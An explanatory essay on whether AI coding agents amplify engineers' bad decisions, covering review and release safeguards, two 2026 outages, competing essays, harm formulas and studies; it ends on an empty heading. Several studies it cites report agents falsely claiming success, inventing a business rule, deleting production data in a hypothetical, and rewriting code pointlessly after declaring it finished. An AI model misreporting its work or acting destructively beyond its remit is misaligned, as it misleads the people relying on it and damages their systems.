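# AI coding agents as a multiplier of bad engineering decisions in organisations

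## How a software change reaches users and what limits the harm when it is wrong

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes whole changes to a program. Earlier AI programming tools mostly completed the line a person was typing. With an agent, a person can describe a change in a sentence or two and get back a finished version within minutes, sometimes across dozens of files.

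Engineers disagree about whether coding agents increase the damage that one bad engineer can cause. Some worry about the error-prone contributor, whose changes are wrong more often than colleagues' changes through inexperience, haste or poor judgement. Such a person used to take days to write a change, colleagues read it before it went anywhere, and automated checks ran on it. If an agent speeds up the writing, the same person may produce wrong changes faster than anyone can check them. Other engineers answer that an agent makes fewer mistakes than a weak engineer, or that correcting faults quickly protects an organisation better than approving changes slowly. Both sides are making claims about what the checks catch, which varies a good deal from one check to another.

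### From a decision to a running system

In an invented example, an engineer at an online shop decides to speed up a slow database by deleting shopping baskets that customers have left untouched for more than 30 days. A small program will do this every night.

She may make a coding slip, such as typing the comparison the wrong way round, so that the program deletes baskets *less* than 30 days old. Or the decision itself may be bad. If the refunds department uses old baskets to settle disputes, deleting them does harm even when the code does exactly what she intended. It is also a bad decision to choose a design that cannot cope with the shop's traffic, or to run a deletion in the wrong environment. An environment is one complete copy of a system. Companies usually keep at least one for testing and one, called "production", that serves real customers, and the two can look alike to the person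 typing the command. Running the deletion in the wrong one may feel like a slip to that person, but the code is correct, so proofreading it would not find the error.

Writing the code already catches some mistakes. The tools that turn code into a running program reject misspelt names and badly formed lines, but they accept a reversed comparison because it is valid code. The programmer's main protection against the bad decision is the time it takes to write the code. To write the deletion by hand, she has to open the files that deal with baskets, and in one of them she may come across the refunds department's query.

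When she has finished, she opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code that others can inspect before it goes in. The pull request shows the lines she added and removed beside a short explanation. Many organisations add a review gate, a rule that the change cannot proceed until a named person or an automated reviewer approves it. A careful reviewer may notice the reversed comparison, and one who once worked with the refunds team may reject the whole idea. Review is usually the last point at which anyone would reject it. But the changed lines do not mention refunds, so nothing in them would alert a reviewer without that knowledge. Length also matters, because few people read 2,000 changed lines as closely as they read 20.

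The test suite, the automated checks that a program must pass after each change, runs at about the same time. Each test sets up a situation and compares the program's result with the expected one. If a test creates a ten-day-old basket, runs the new program and then checks that the basket still exists, it fails, and the engineer learns of her mistake within minutes. But tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. An engineer who believes that nobody needs old baskets will write a test to confirm that they are gone, and it will pass.

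She then merges the change, which means she accepts it into the shared code. Some poor work never affects users, even after it is merged. A clumsy program that gives the right answers adds technical debt (shortcuts in code that make later changes slower or riskier), which is a problem for whoever has to edit it next.

For everything else, the next protection is a staged release, in which the company gives the change to a small share of users or machines first and widens it only if nothing breaks. Microsoft described its own version after an earlier outage, in a statement that appears in TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*. Changes normally pass through five groups of machines, or "rings", over several days, starting with machines that hold no customer data, then those only Microsoft's staff use, then customers'. That time, a latent defect made the release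 system misread its instructions, and the change went to all five rings at once. Even when the rings work, they are best suited to faults that show up quickly. If the comparison is reversed, shoppers in the first group lose fresh baskets and complain the same morning, but if the decision was bad, nothing looks broken until a refunds clerk looks for a basket some weeks later.

The last safeguard is rollback, which returns a running system to its state before a faulty change. Rollback does not detect faults, but it can shorten the harm they cause. It works better on code than on data. Rolling back the nightly program stops further deletions but does not restore the baskets already deleted. To recover those, the shop needs a separate copy of its records.

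An escaped error is a mistake that passes review and tests and reaches users. Organisations often track the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a failure needing immediate repair. This rate means little without the number of releases. A team with 100 releases a month and a 5% rate has five failures, while a team with 300 releases and a 4% rate has twelve. The rate also counts a failure that ten people notice the same as one that ten million notice.

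### Blast radius

Blast radius is the number of users, systems or records that a single faulty change or action can harm. The author of a change has some influence over its blast radius, but the system often has more.

Suppose an engineer means to close idle connections after three seconds but types three milliseconds. If the setting lives in a file on one of 200 servers, that server drops its connections and the other 199 pick up the work. If all 200 servers read the setting from one central place, the same typo takes the service down for everyone. Microsoft's notice *MO1181369* (2025) describes a real case, an outage on 29 October 2025 whose preliminary root cause was one problematic configuration change to a portion of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. The effects lasted a little over eight hours and may have reached anyone trying to use the affected Microsoft 365 services.

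Restricted permissions limit the harm from mistakes. An engineer whose account can delete only test data can do little damage, even with a serious error. To judge the danger a contributor poses, a company therefore has to consider what that person's changes can affect and what else depends on it, as well as how error-prone the person is.

As a very rough sum, the harm that an organisation's releases do in a month is

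releases × change failure rate × average blast radius × average time to repair.

The averages can mislead, since one enormous failure can do more harm than hundreds of small ones. The calculation is still useful for sorting out disagreements. For example, the claims that agents raise the number of releases and that they speed up repairs concern different terms in it, so both could be right.

### Two routine changes in November 2026

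Two very large systems failed a day apart in mid-November 2026. Roda writes in *When nobody checks the work* that neither failure has a known link to AI. Microsoft has said that AI agents had nothing to do with the first. Officials did not connect the second to SMART, an AI-powered planning system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had extended nationwide three days before the failure. The two cases therefore give some idea of what people and ordinary procedures let through without AI, which anyone who blames an outage on AI needs for comparison.

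The first failure cut customers off from Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and disrupted much of the rest of Microsoft 365, its package of online office software. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* dates the impact from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. In its final incident report, Microsoft (2026) attributes the failure to a latent Windows defect in the network gateway servers, through which customers connect to Exchange Online. The defect existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, and it made the servers stop responding under increased load. The load rose because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would not have caused any disruption without the defect.

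Microsoft had introduced the defect four months earlier, in a Windows fix made specially for the gateways and rolled out in July, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report. Microsoft's laboratory tests missed the problem because the test machines had fewer processor cores than the newer production servers and handled a different mix of traffic. The fix then ran for more than three months without trouble. A staged release with a day or two of monitoring at each ring would have had little chance of catching a fault like this, which appeared only under the conditions of one particular busy Thursday.

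A protective mechanism turned a fault into a global Outlook outage. When servers locked up, the service automatically moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then locked up too. More than 80% of the servers had stopped responding in under two hours. Barriers that should have kept the failure inside one region did not hold, and the preliminary report did not establish why. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) cites problem reports from 74 countries and territories within about an hour.

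Rollback was slow to help. Office Watch explains that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not work because the faulty change was months old. An engineer looking for the cause among that day's changes would have found only a routine shift of traffic. Engineers began to restore the earlier code at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours into the outage, and had to bring servers back in batches because the waiting traffic overloaded each machine as it restarted. Microsoft's preliminary report put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated fault, whereas the final report attributed it to planned maintenance.

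On the afternoon of 13 November the FAA stopped all departures in the United States. According to the FAA account summarised in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026), instability had spread from about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time across 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. More than 1.5 million passengers faced disruption, but the stop was a safeguard because it spared controllers from managing full traffic with intermittent radar and communications.

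The trouble started at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician was installing one router, a device that directs network traffic, as part of a routine replacement of copper lines with fibre. He worked for L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's telecommunications. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress a preliminary root cause of "bad installation". According to the testimony in Salina Post's *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026), technicians had tried the installation on 21 October and failed. On 13 November the router again would not configure itself properly because of a fault in the main fibre line. The technician did not know about the fault, and he "forced it through". A backup copper line then carried a flood of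 signalling messages across the network.

The contractor, L3Harris (2026), instead attributes the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router. Years of analysis and testing had not revealed the incompatibility, and a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit had made it worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new router, believes that it worked as the installer had configured it. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told the Associated Press that the differing explanations may be an attempt to avoid liability. He may well be right, but the FAA's and L3Harris's accounts are compatible, because the FAA identifies the act that set off the flood and L3Harris identifies the weakness that let a single device overwhelm a national network. Bedford himself conceded the weakness when he spoke of "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's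 design.

Officials described the technician as an experienced Air Force veteran who had done the same work many times. Crews had installed the same devices on the network at least 68 times without trouble, which amounts to a long staged release, although Salina Post mentions that another router, installed in Texas a few weeks before the one in Arkansas, also had problems. Continuing with a device that would not configure was arguably a bad decision, but on most networks it would have disconnected only one site. Here, as Roda points out, the backup communications ran on the same network as the primary ones, so there was no independent fallback.

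Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy telling senators that the FAA must give "more stringent oversight to our contractors". A supervisor might have halted the second attempt in Arkansas, but the vulnerability would still have been there for the next installer.

### Where a coding agent enters the sequence

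The engineer at the online shop now has a coding agent. She types one sentence asking for a nightly job that deletes baskets older than 30 days. A few minutes later she has the program, a set of tests and a written explanation for the pull request.

Her instruction to the agent contains her bad decision. She has not opened the files that deal with baskets, so she has had no chance to notice the refunds query. The agent may find it while searching the code and flag it, or it may not. Both the code and the tests are based on her instruction, so the tests will not reveal that it was wrong. Her reviewer gets a tidy pull request that doesn't show how much thought went into it, and gets more pull requests if her colleagues work the same way. Staged release and rollback work as they do for code written by people, but when many changes go out together it takes longer to find the one that broke something.

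All this assumes that the agent's work goes through a pull request, which it sometimes does not. People describe three different situations as AI "causing" a failure, and the safeguards that remain in place are very different in each. Accounts of Amazon's outages, for example, are hard to follow unless the reader distinguishes the three.

In the mildest case, a person asks an AI system for advice and follows it. For example, an engineer asks how to clear space in the database and gets a confident wrong answer. If she writes the advice into code, it goes through the usual review and tests, but if she runs it as a command on the production database, the only safeguard is the limits on her own account. An old wiki page or a mistaken colleague could have given her the same bad advice.

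People ordinarily use a coding agent to write code that they then submit themselves, as in the shop example. Every step from pull request to rollback still applies. It is an open question whether those steps keep working when changes arrive faster and the person submitting them understands them less well.

An agent can also act directly on live systems. Suppose an engineer gives it her login and asks it to fix a slow database, and the agent deletes data in production. The deletion bypasses code review, the test suite and any staged rollout. The harm then depends on what the login can reach, whether the system requires a person to confirm deletions, and whether the organisation has a backup that the agent cannot change or delete.

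## The argument that AI multiplies bad decisions, and the argument that it does not

Engineers worried about harmful colleagues long before coding agents existed. G. Gordon Schulmeyer called the worst of them "net negative producing programmers", meaning people whose mistakes harm a team more than their work helps it. AkitaOnRails' *[Off-Topic] Net Negative Producing Programmer* (2009) repeats his conclusion that removing a poor performer can often help a team more than adding a good one. Such programmers can be hard to spot. According to a catalogue entry also titled *Net Negative Producing Programmer*, they introduce more defects than their colleagues and take longer to fix them, but their nominal output, such as lines of code, is average or better.

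A coding agent raises nominal output. In two essays, working programmers reach opposite conclusions about whether it also increases the damage from bad decisions.

### Zechner's argument

Mario Zechner created Pi, a framework for building coding agents, so he does not oppose the technology. In his essay of 25 March 2026, *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (Zechner, 2026), he concedes that people and agents both make mistakes, and that most single mistakes, such as a useless function or some duplicated code, are harmless. He is interested in what used to stop such mistakes from piling up.

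Nobody can type 20,000 lines in a few hours, so even a very careless programmer can add only so many errors to a program in a day. People also learn from their errors, sometimes because a colleague shouts at them, but an agent will go on making the same error until somebody notices and writes an instruction against it. And programmers have to work every day in the code they have spoiled, so they eventually spend some time cleaning it up, or their employer fires them and someone else does it.

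Someone who runs several agents in parallel and doesn't read the results doesn't feel the effects of their errors, which accumulate as fast as the agents can write code. Each agent works from a partial view of the program and has no access to the other agents' sessions, so it duplicates functions that its search failed to find. As the program grows, the search finds a smaller share of the relevant code. Zechner writes that large companies need years to produce a program so tangled that nobody can safely change it, and he thinks two people with agents can do so in weeks.

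The damage appears late, when the agents can't add a feature or a release deletes users' data. The tests are little help at that point, because agents wrote those too. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, also reports that mistakes that make code harder to change may come to light only weeks or months later, and that its author's 20-odd years of programming mattered most with these mistakes. Delay makes faults harder to fix even where AI plays no known part, as Microsoft found when it tried to undo the old fault behind its Exchange Online outage.

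Zechner recommends limiting the code agents produce each day to the amount their user can review, and writing a system's overall structure by hand. Orosz (2026), in *Ideas*, also recommends slowing down, and Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, makes a related argument for limiting the rate of incoming changes.

Zechner acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal. It consists of buggy products, news reports and stories he has heard from companies. He also aims his criticism mainly at unattended agents, whoever owns them. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), an episode of the podcast DevOps Paradox, applies the idea directly to bad engineers. Its show notes describe a bad engineer with a laptop as much worse than one with a calculator, and then raise the prospect of giving that engineer AI.

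### Harm per week

The claim is easier to examine as a formula. For one contributor,

expected harm per week = N × p × (1 − d) × R.

Here N is the number of changes the contributor submits in a week, p is the share of them that are wrong, d is the share of the wrong ones that review and tests catch, and R is the average harm from an error they miss. This is close to the sum in the previous section. The product p × (1 − d) corresponds to the change failure rate, and R covers both blast radius and time to repair.

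A hypothetical engineer writes five changes a week by hand. One in ten is wrong, and the checks catch 80% of the wrong ones. That gives 5 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.1 escaped errors a week, or one every ten weeks. With an agent, he submits 20 changes a week. One in ten is still wrong, but his reviewers can't keep up and now catch only half of the wrong ones. That gives 20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 1 escaped error a week.

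Harm has gone up tenfold although the engineer's error rate has not changed. He makes four times as many changes, and the weaker checks miss 2.5 times as large a share of his errors. To get back to 0.1 escaped errors a week, his error rate would have to fall from 10% to 1%, or to 2.5% if the checks still caught 80% of errors. If his error rate stayed at 10%, the checks would have to catch 95%.

An agent could plausibly make someone four times as accurate. A tenfold improvement is less plausible, so much depends on whether d holds up.

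### Why the checks may weaken

Suppose one reviewer can handle 25 changes a week, which is 1.6 hours for each in a 40-hour week. If changes arrive at random and some take longer to read than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the mean time to clear one, including the wait, as

1 / (25 − arrivals) weeks.

A team of four who each submit five changes a week submits 20 in total, and each change clears in 0.2 weeks, or one working day. At 24 changes a week, an increase of a fifth, each takes a full week to clear, five times as long. At 25 or more, the backlog grows without end.

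Suppose the error-prone engineer on this team now gets an agent and goes from five changes a week to 20. The reviewer then receives 35 changes a week, and her backlog grows by about ten a week. She can restore the one-day turnaround only by clearing 40 a week, at an hour each. The team can see the delay but not how carefully she reads, so careful reading is the obvious thing to give up.

If she does, she reads everybody's changes less carefully. Suppose the other three engineers make 15 changes a week and 5% of them are wrong. An average of 0.15 bad changes a week used to get through review, and 0.375 get through once she catches only half. The extra failures would appear under the names of engineers who had not changed how they work, so a company that looked only at whose change broke the system would miss the cause.

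Real teams can also add reviewers, refuse changes or use automated reviewers, and some engineers would abolish human review altogether. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads to work out how engineers think agents affect review. Many of those engineers report that a heavier review load makes reviewers read less deeply and care less, and that polished AI code makes them less vigilant. This theory is drawn from opinions, and Agarwal and colleagues say it still needs testing. They think a team's expertise and review process determine whether an agent does good or harm.

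One company has come close to running the queue experiment in practice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software firm whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level by April 2026, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The firm avoided an overwhelming backlog by sending much of the work to automated reviewers instead of human ones.

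So the pressure on human review at that firm was real. It is unclear whether d fell, because d includes whatever the automated reviewers and tests caught, and nobody counted the errors they missed. The pressure extends well beyond one firm. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million pull requests from agents in June 2026.

### Whether errors compound

The formula treats each change as a separate event with a fixed chance, p, of being wrong. But Zechner thinks earlier errors make later changes more likely to fail, which would mean p rises over time.

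Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested something very like this. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agents handled each request in a fresh conversation, working on the code left from earlier requests, and never learned whether their work had passed the hidden tests. On average, they completed 95% of individual requests but 51% of the chains.

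Most of that contrast is arithmetic, not evidence of compounding. If each of 20 requests had an independent 5% chance of failing, only about 36% of chains (0.95²⁰) would have no failures. (More than 36% eventually succeeded because agents sometimes repaired earlier mistakes.) Comparing starting points gives better evidence of compounding. Requests failed about twice as often on broken code as on clean code. Requests on broken code also failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the *same* requests did on the human developers' code, so harder requests can't explain the difference. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of requests that built on no failed requests and 61.1% of those that built on three or more. The agents eventually repaired only 14–33% of test failures.

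Zechner is right, then, that unnoticed errors lead to more errors. But Cuadron and Gupta also found that agent code which had passed its checks was nearly as good to build on as human code, with a gap of at most four points. Telling agents only that a request had failed, and giving them one attempt at repair, raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. The compounding came from mistakes that nobody had flagged, and the experiment gave agents no outside check, so a team with a decent test suite should see less of it.

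The evidence on slower decay is mixed. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measured how code changes when agents extend it repeatedly. The agents' code became redundant and convoluted faster than a sample of human-maintained Python projects did, and better prompts improved the initial code but did not stop the decline. But *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by Larsen and Moghaddam that found no change in the number of "architectural smells", or signs of poor overall structure, in Java projects that had adopted agents. People in those projects may have kept cleaning up the code, or the decay may take longer to show.

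### Goedecke's argument

Sean Goedecke's *AI makes weak engineers less harmful* approaches the problem from the daily experience of working with weak engineers. Goedecke agrees with Schulmeyer that some engineers are net-negative. He thinks ability in software is heavy-tailed, meaning that the strongest engineers produce far more than the average and the weakest create problems that their colleagues must solve. Technical leads have always had to plan around this, by keeping critical work away from certain people or by having someone watch over them.

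He thinks agents have made the worst changes less bad. Such a colleague might once have submitted a change that could never have worked. The worst he now expects is an ordinary AI-written change, wrong in some ways and baffling in others, but functional line by line. He invites readers to try making mistakes on purpose with an agent. He says it will flag a loop that may never end, or an attempt to store one customer's data under a label that all customers share, but will still miss subtle errors, especially those that depend on other parts of the program.

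Goedecke's extreme case is an engineer who pastes colleagues' messages into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and pastes back the reply. The company is paying a salary for something it could get from a subscription, and the engineer probably learns very little. He would still rather work with this engineer than with "an unwitting saboteur".

In terms of the formula, Goedecke claims that p falls. For the invented engineer, a fall from 10% to 2.5% would cancel the effect of making 20 changes a week, provided that d stayed at 80%. But d also depends on which errors the agent removes. Suppose 10% of the engineer's changes are wrong, made up of 8 percentage points of blunders that any reviewer would spot and 2 points of subtle errors that no reviewer would. The checks therefore catch 80% of the errors. An agent that eliminates every blunder brings p down to 2%, but d drops to zero because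 only subtle errors remain, so 2% of changes still end in an escaped error.

The agent would still help, because the reviewer would no longer spend time sending back nonsense and might use that time to look for the subtle errors. Goedecke may mostly have noticed this benefit, since his essay is largely about how weak engineers burden their colleagues. But each change would be no safer for customers, and at 20 changes a week they would meet four times as many errors as before.

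### Slips and wrong decisions

The online shop's engineer had a bad plan to delete old baskets that the refunds department needs. Nearly all of Goedecke's examples of what agents object to are slips in the code, and the engineer's plan is not a slip of that kind. Viktor Farcic, a host of DevOps Paradox, worries that an agent that has understood a request will carry it out competently even if the request was a mistake.

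Agents are plausibly better at correcting slips than bad decisions because slips are more likely to trigger an error message. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent operating a company's business software. A misspelt field name produced an immediate error message that the agent could react to, but a poor business choice or a breach of policy usually produced nothing. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good or bad. In one case it invented a rule that damaged LED boards must be stored in the fridge, and wrote working code based on it.

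*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) tested judgement more directly. It has 60 tasks by very senior engineers, mostly in companies' private code, and ten of the requests rest on a false premise. An agent can fail a task even when its code works, for example by not mentioning a danger. In one task, the user asks the agent to correct a typo in a Terraform file, which describes an organisation's cloud equipment. The correction is trivial, but deploying it could replace a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers, so a good answer includes a warning before anyone deploys the change.

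Another task closely resembles the shop's baskets. A user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations between organisations, which the app already had. Claude Opus 5.5 came across the relevant code while working but still built a second system, with a new interface, a new database structure and 267 passing tests. Finding the refunds query would not have helped the shop if the agent had then ignored it in the same way.

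The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of attempts. The engineers built every task around a point where a leading model had failed, so this doesn't mean that agents mishandle half of all ordinary requests. It also doesn't test Goedecke's claim that agents beat *weak* engineers, because nobody gave weak engineers the 60 tasks. I would not rely on the figure for long for either argument, because the previous version, Fable 5.1, passed 32.2%.

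Agents are also not very good at telling people to stop. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly ask five models to tidy the same small programs, over ten rounds, without giving a reason. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. All five models kept editing, in the worst case rewriting 31 times the volume of the original code before first leaving it unchanged, and they resumed editing after saying the job was finished. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which newer ones have since replaced. The simulated user was deliberately unreasonable, but the models would also have gone along with a real person who wanted pointless rewrites.

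The effect therefore depends largely on why someone makes mistakes. An agent probably helps the engineer Goedecke describes, who is inexperienced and makes blunders but accepts correction. It also makes it easier for a hasty engineer to rush. Goedecke makes an exception for confident people with poor judgement. He writes that many net-negative engineers are "strongly convinced in their own wrong opinions" about how to build software, and don't hand their thinking over to AI. If they use it only to write code, p may hardly change while N rises.

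### Three ways to count the harm

The two sides disagree partly because they are counting different things. The table uses invented figures, with correct changes as a rough measure of useful work.

| Case | Changes a week | Wrong (p) | Caught (d) | Escaped errors per 100 changes | Escaped errors per week | Escaped errors per 100 correct changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5 | 10% | 80% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
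| Agent, same accuracy, weaker checks | 20 | 10% | 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Agent, better accuracy, weaker checks | 20 | 3% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Agent, better accuracy, same checks | 20 | 2.5% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the third row, each change is safer than it was by hand, but customers encounter three times as many errors a week. With 20 changes and checks that catch half of the errors, changes are safer and weekly errors still rise at any error rate between 1% and 4%. Goedecke would then be right about each change, and Zechner about the weekly total.

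He and colleagues report that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, pull requests per developer had risen 1.8-fold. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, had risen by 40% per month but fallen by about a fifth per change. The study acknowledges that a revert is only a rough sign of an error, because someone has to notice the error first.

Which count matters depends on how much damage an error does. Suppose a correct change is worth one day of work and an escaped error does 30 days of damage. By hand, the engineer contributes 4.5 days of value a week and does 3 days of damage, so he is slightly useful. In the second row he contributes 18 days of value and does 30 of damage, so he now does more harm than good, even though he is no worse an engineer. In the third row he contributes 19.4 days of value and does 9 of damage. Most companies would gladly accept that, even though the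 damage is three times what he did by hand. They might not if the errors could destroy medical records, because no number of extra features would make up for that.

Counting correct changes also overstates how much useful work was done. Opus 5.5's second donation system passed all its tests, so it would count as a success in the table, but it left the charity app with two versions of the same feature to maintain.

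### What each side predicts

If Zechner is right, escaped errors per week should rise after a team adopts agents, and rise most where people and tests can no longer keep up with the changes they check. The damage should also lag adoption, so a team might have several good months before old faults surface and new features start taking longer. A daily limit on agent output should prevent much of this. If teams multiplied their output without such a limit and still had no more failures a year or two later, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

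If Goedecke is right, the weakest engineers' changes will fail less often than before agents, and the gap between them and their strong colleagues will narrow. Their remaining mistakes should be harder to spot, and senior engineers should spend less time rescuing the weaker ones. He would be wrong if weak engineers' changes failed as often as before, even if the company's total number of failures changed.

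A company-wide average can't show whether AI multiplies bad decisions, because it mixes careful engineers with careless ones. A proper test would compare each engineer's error rate before and after they got an agent. A study by He and colleagues broke down output by seniority. Adopting AI raised output by about 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the staff grade above them, but the differences between grades were not statistically significant. So there is no sign that agents speed up juniors more than everyone else, although seniority is not a reliable guide to how careful an engineer is.

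The two essays are compatible when it comes to the confident engineer with bad ideas. Goedecke doesn't claim that agents make this engineer better, and Zechner's argument implies that agents make him faster.

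## Controlled experiments on people and agents

To learn whether agents make error-prone engineers safer or more dangerous, a researcher would ideally recruit engineers with a record of bad changes, give agents to a random half, and count everyone's faulty releases for a year. Actual trials are much smaller. Most give freelancers or volunteers a programming task lasting an hour or two, let some of them use an AI tool, and compare the results.

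People who choose AI tools differ from people who avoid them. Random assignment roughly evens out differences in skill and care, so if there is a large gap between the groups, the tool probably caused it. This lets a trial establish cause and effect, but only for the task tested. Nobody releases the code to customers, so it can't cause outages. Participants leave after a few hours, before small faults can pile up, and they usually work without colleagues who review their changes. Trials are therefore most useful for estimating p in the harm formula, the share of changes that are wrong, and somewhat useful for estimating N, the number of changes.

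The tools tested also become outdated quickly. Even the 2026 trials that looked for errors in people's code used chat assistants and code completion, which do much less on their own than current coding agents.

### Errors in the finished code

Early trials mostly measured speed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a small web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, took 55.8% less time. Two trials from 2026 come closer to measuring p, because the researchers inspected what people had written.

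*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of 53 developers, who used no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Everyone wrote part of a website on which people register, log in and keep a list of links. The researchers asked them to pay attention to security, then gave each working program one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. If Gemini made no difference, differences this large would turn up about 8% of the time, so the improvement may not be real.

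Most of the apparent gain came from a drop in two well-known mistakes. Unsafe password storage fell from 40% of programs written without AI to 19% of those written with it. Openings for SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary form, fell from 21% to about 10%. But 96% of programs without AI and about 95% with it were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request. Failures to check users' input hardly changed. The scores exclude programs that didn't work, which came from six people without AI, twelve with free Gemini and three with paid Gemini.

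In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one task with Copilot and another without, randomising the order of the tasks and which one was done with Copilot. The easier task was to open a secure connection to a server. Everyone completed it, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to write a program that counts a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. Of the 22 developers who tried it with Copilot, 20 got it working, compared with 10 of the 22 who tried it without.

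Two security researchers then read all the working and nearly working code, and no program was fully secure. In the easier task, for example, no program checked that the certificate it received belonged to the intended server, so an attacker could have impersonated that server. Participants knew that the researchers would judge security.

Every attempt at the Gmail task was either broken or insecure, with or without Copilot. Running the program would have exposed the problem in 12 of the 22 unaided attempts, but in only two of the 22 with Copilot. The number of programs that worked but were insecure doubled, from 10 to 20. Part of that increase is due to speed, since with more time the other 12 unaided people might have finished programs that were no safer. Still, Copilot removed most of the errors that running the program would reveal and left the security flaws.

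Copilot could have written more secure code if people had asked, but only two of the 44 participants deliberately raised security in their prompts. When the researchers later added a request to improve the code "based on security best practices", Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified connection standard and 42% of the missing server checks. It never mentioned several of the gaps in the Gmail programs.

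Older security experiments, which Mousavi and colleagues also review, had mixed results. In one, with 47 students and professionals, code written with an AI assistant was less secure. Another, with 58 students, found at most a 10% rise in critical security bugs. In a third, with 25 people, code written with AI help was safer on the harder of two problems. The trials don't show that AI help generally makes code less secure, or that it reliably lowers p.

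### Whether weaker contributors gain more

Goedecke's claim concerns weak engineers in particular, and Jost and colleagues did divide their participants by whether they had any security experience, such as a course or a job that involved security. These are the average scores out of five:

| Security experience | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (56 people) | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
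| Some (82 people) | 1.81 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

People without security experience seem to have gained much more from Gemini than those with it, and with the paid version they overtook them. Goedecke would expect this, but the evidence is weak because each cell holds between 17 and 31 people and the researchers' statistical model had no term for whether Gemini helped one group more than the other. Oddly, security experience made no difference without AI, perhaps because a short course is not much of a qualification.

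Taken at face value, the table shows that paid Gemini cut the average number of weaknesses per program from 3.2 to about 2.3 for people without security experience. They could therefore write 38% more programs before their total number of weaknesses exceeded its old level. For people with experience, the margin is only about 6%. At the software firm He and colleagues studied, pull requests per developer rose by 80%, which would exceed both margins.

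In the study by Jost and colleagues, general programming experience predicted safer code. An increase of one standard deviation, or about five years, was associated with 23% higher odds of avoiding a weakness according to the regression table, though the text also gives 43%. They conclude that Gemini can't fully replace experience. In the trial by Mousavi and colleagues, more experienced programmers were more likely to get the Gmail task working, with or without Copilot. But years of experience are only a rough indication of how careful a programmer is. In the coding sessions of *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems that their instructions had not mentioned, and one had learned to program before AI tools and the other after.

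The speed trials differ on which developers gain most from AI. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of them. Across three companies and 4,867 developers, access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and by more among juniors. The share of successful builds, a crude measure of quality, fell at one of the companies but not in the pooled results. In a trial with about 100 people at ANZ Bank, the programmers least proficient in Python sped up most, and code written with Copilot had fewer bugs. That result is the most favourable to Goedecke, although the tasks were self-contained algorithm problems with clear right answers. By contrast, in a trial of 96 Google engineers, people who spent more of their day coding were faster with AI. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), which reports that trial, estimates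 a 21% time saving with a wide margin of error. According to *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of the field, expertise, the novelty of the task and the age of the program can even reverse the effect.

None of these trials selected people for haste or bad judgement, and the researchers had already decided what to build. The trials therefore provide some evidence about inexperienced contributors but very little about confident ones with poor ideas, who would have had no chance to act on those ideas.

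### Speed, and how people judge their own work

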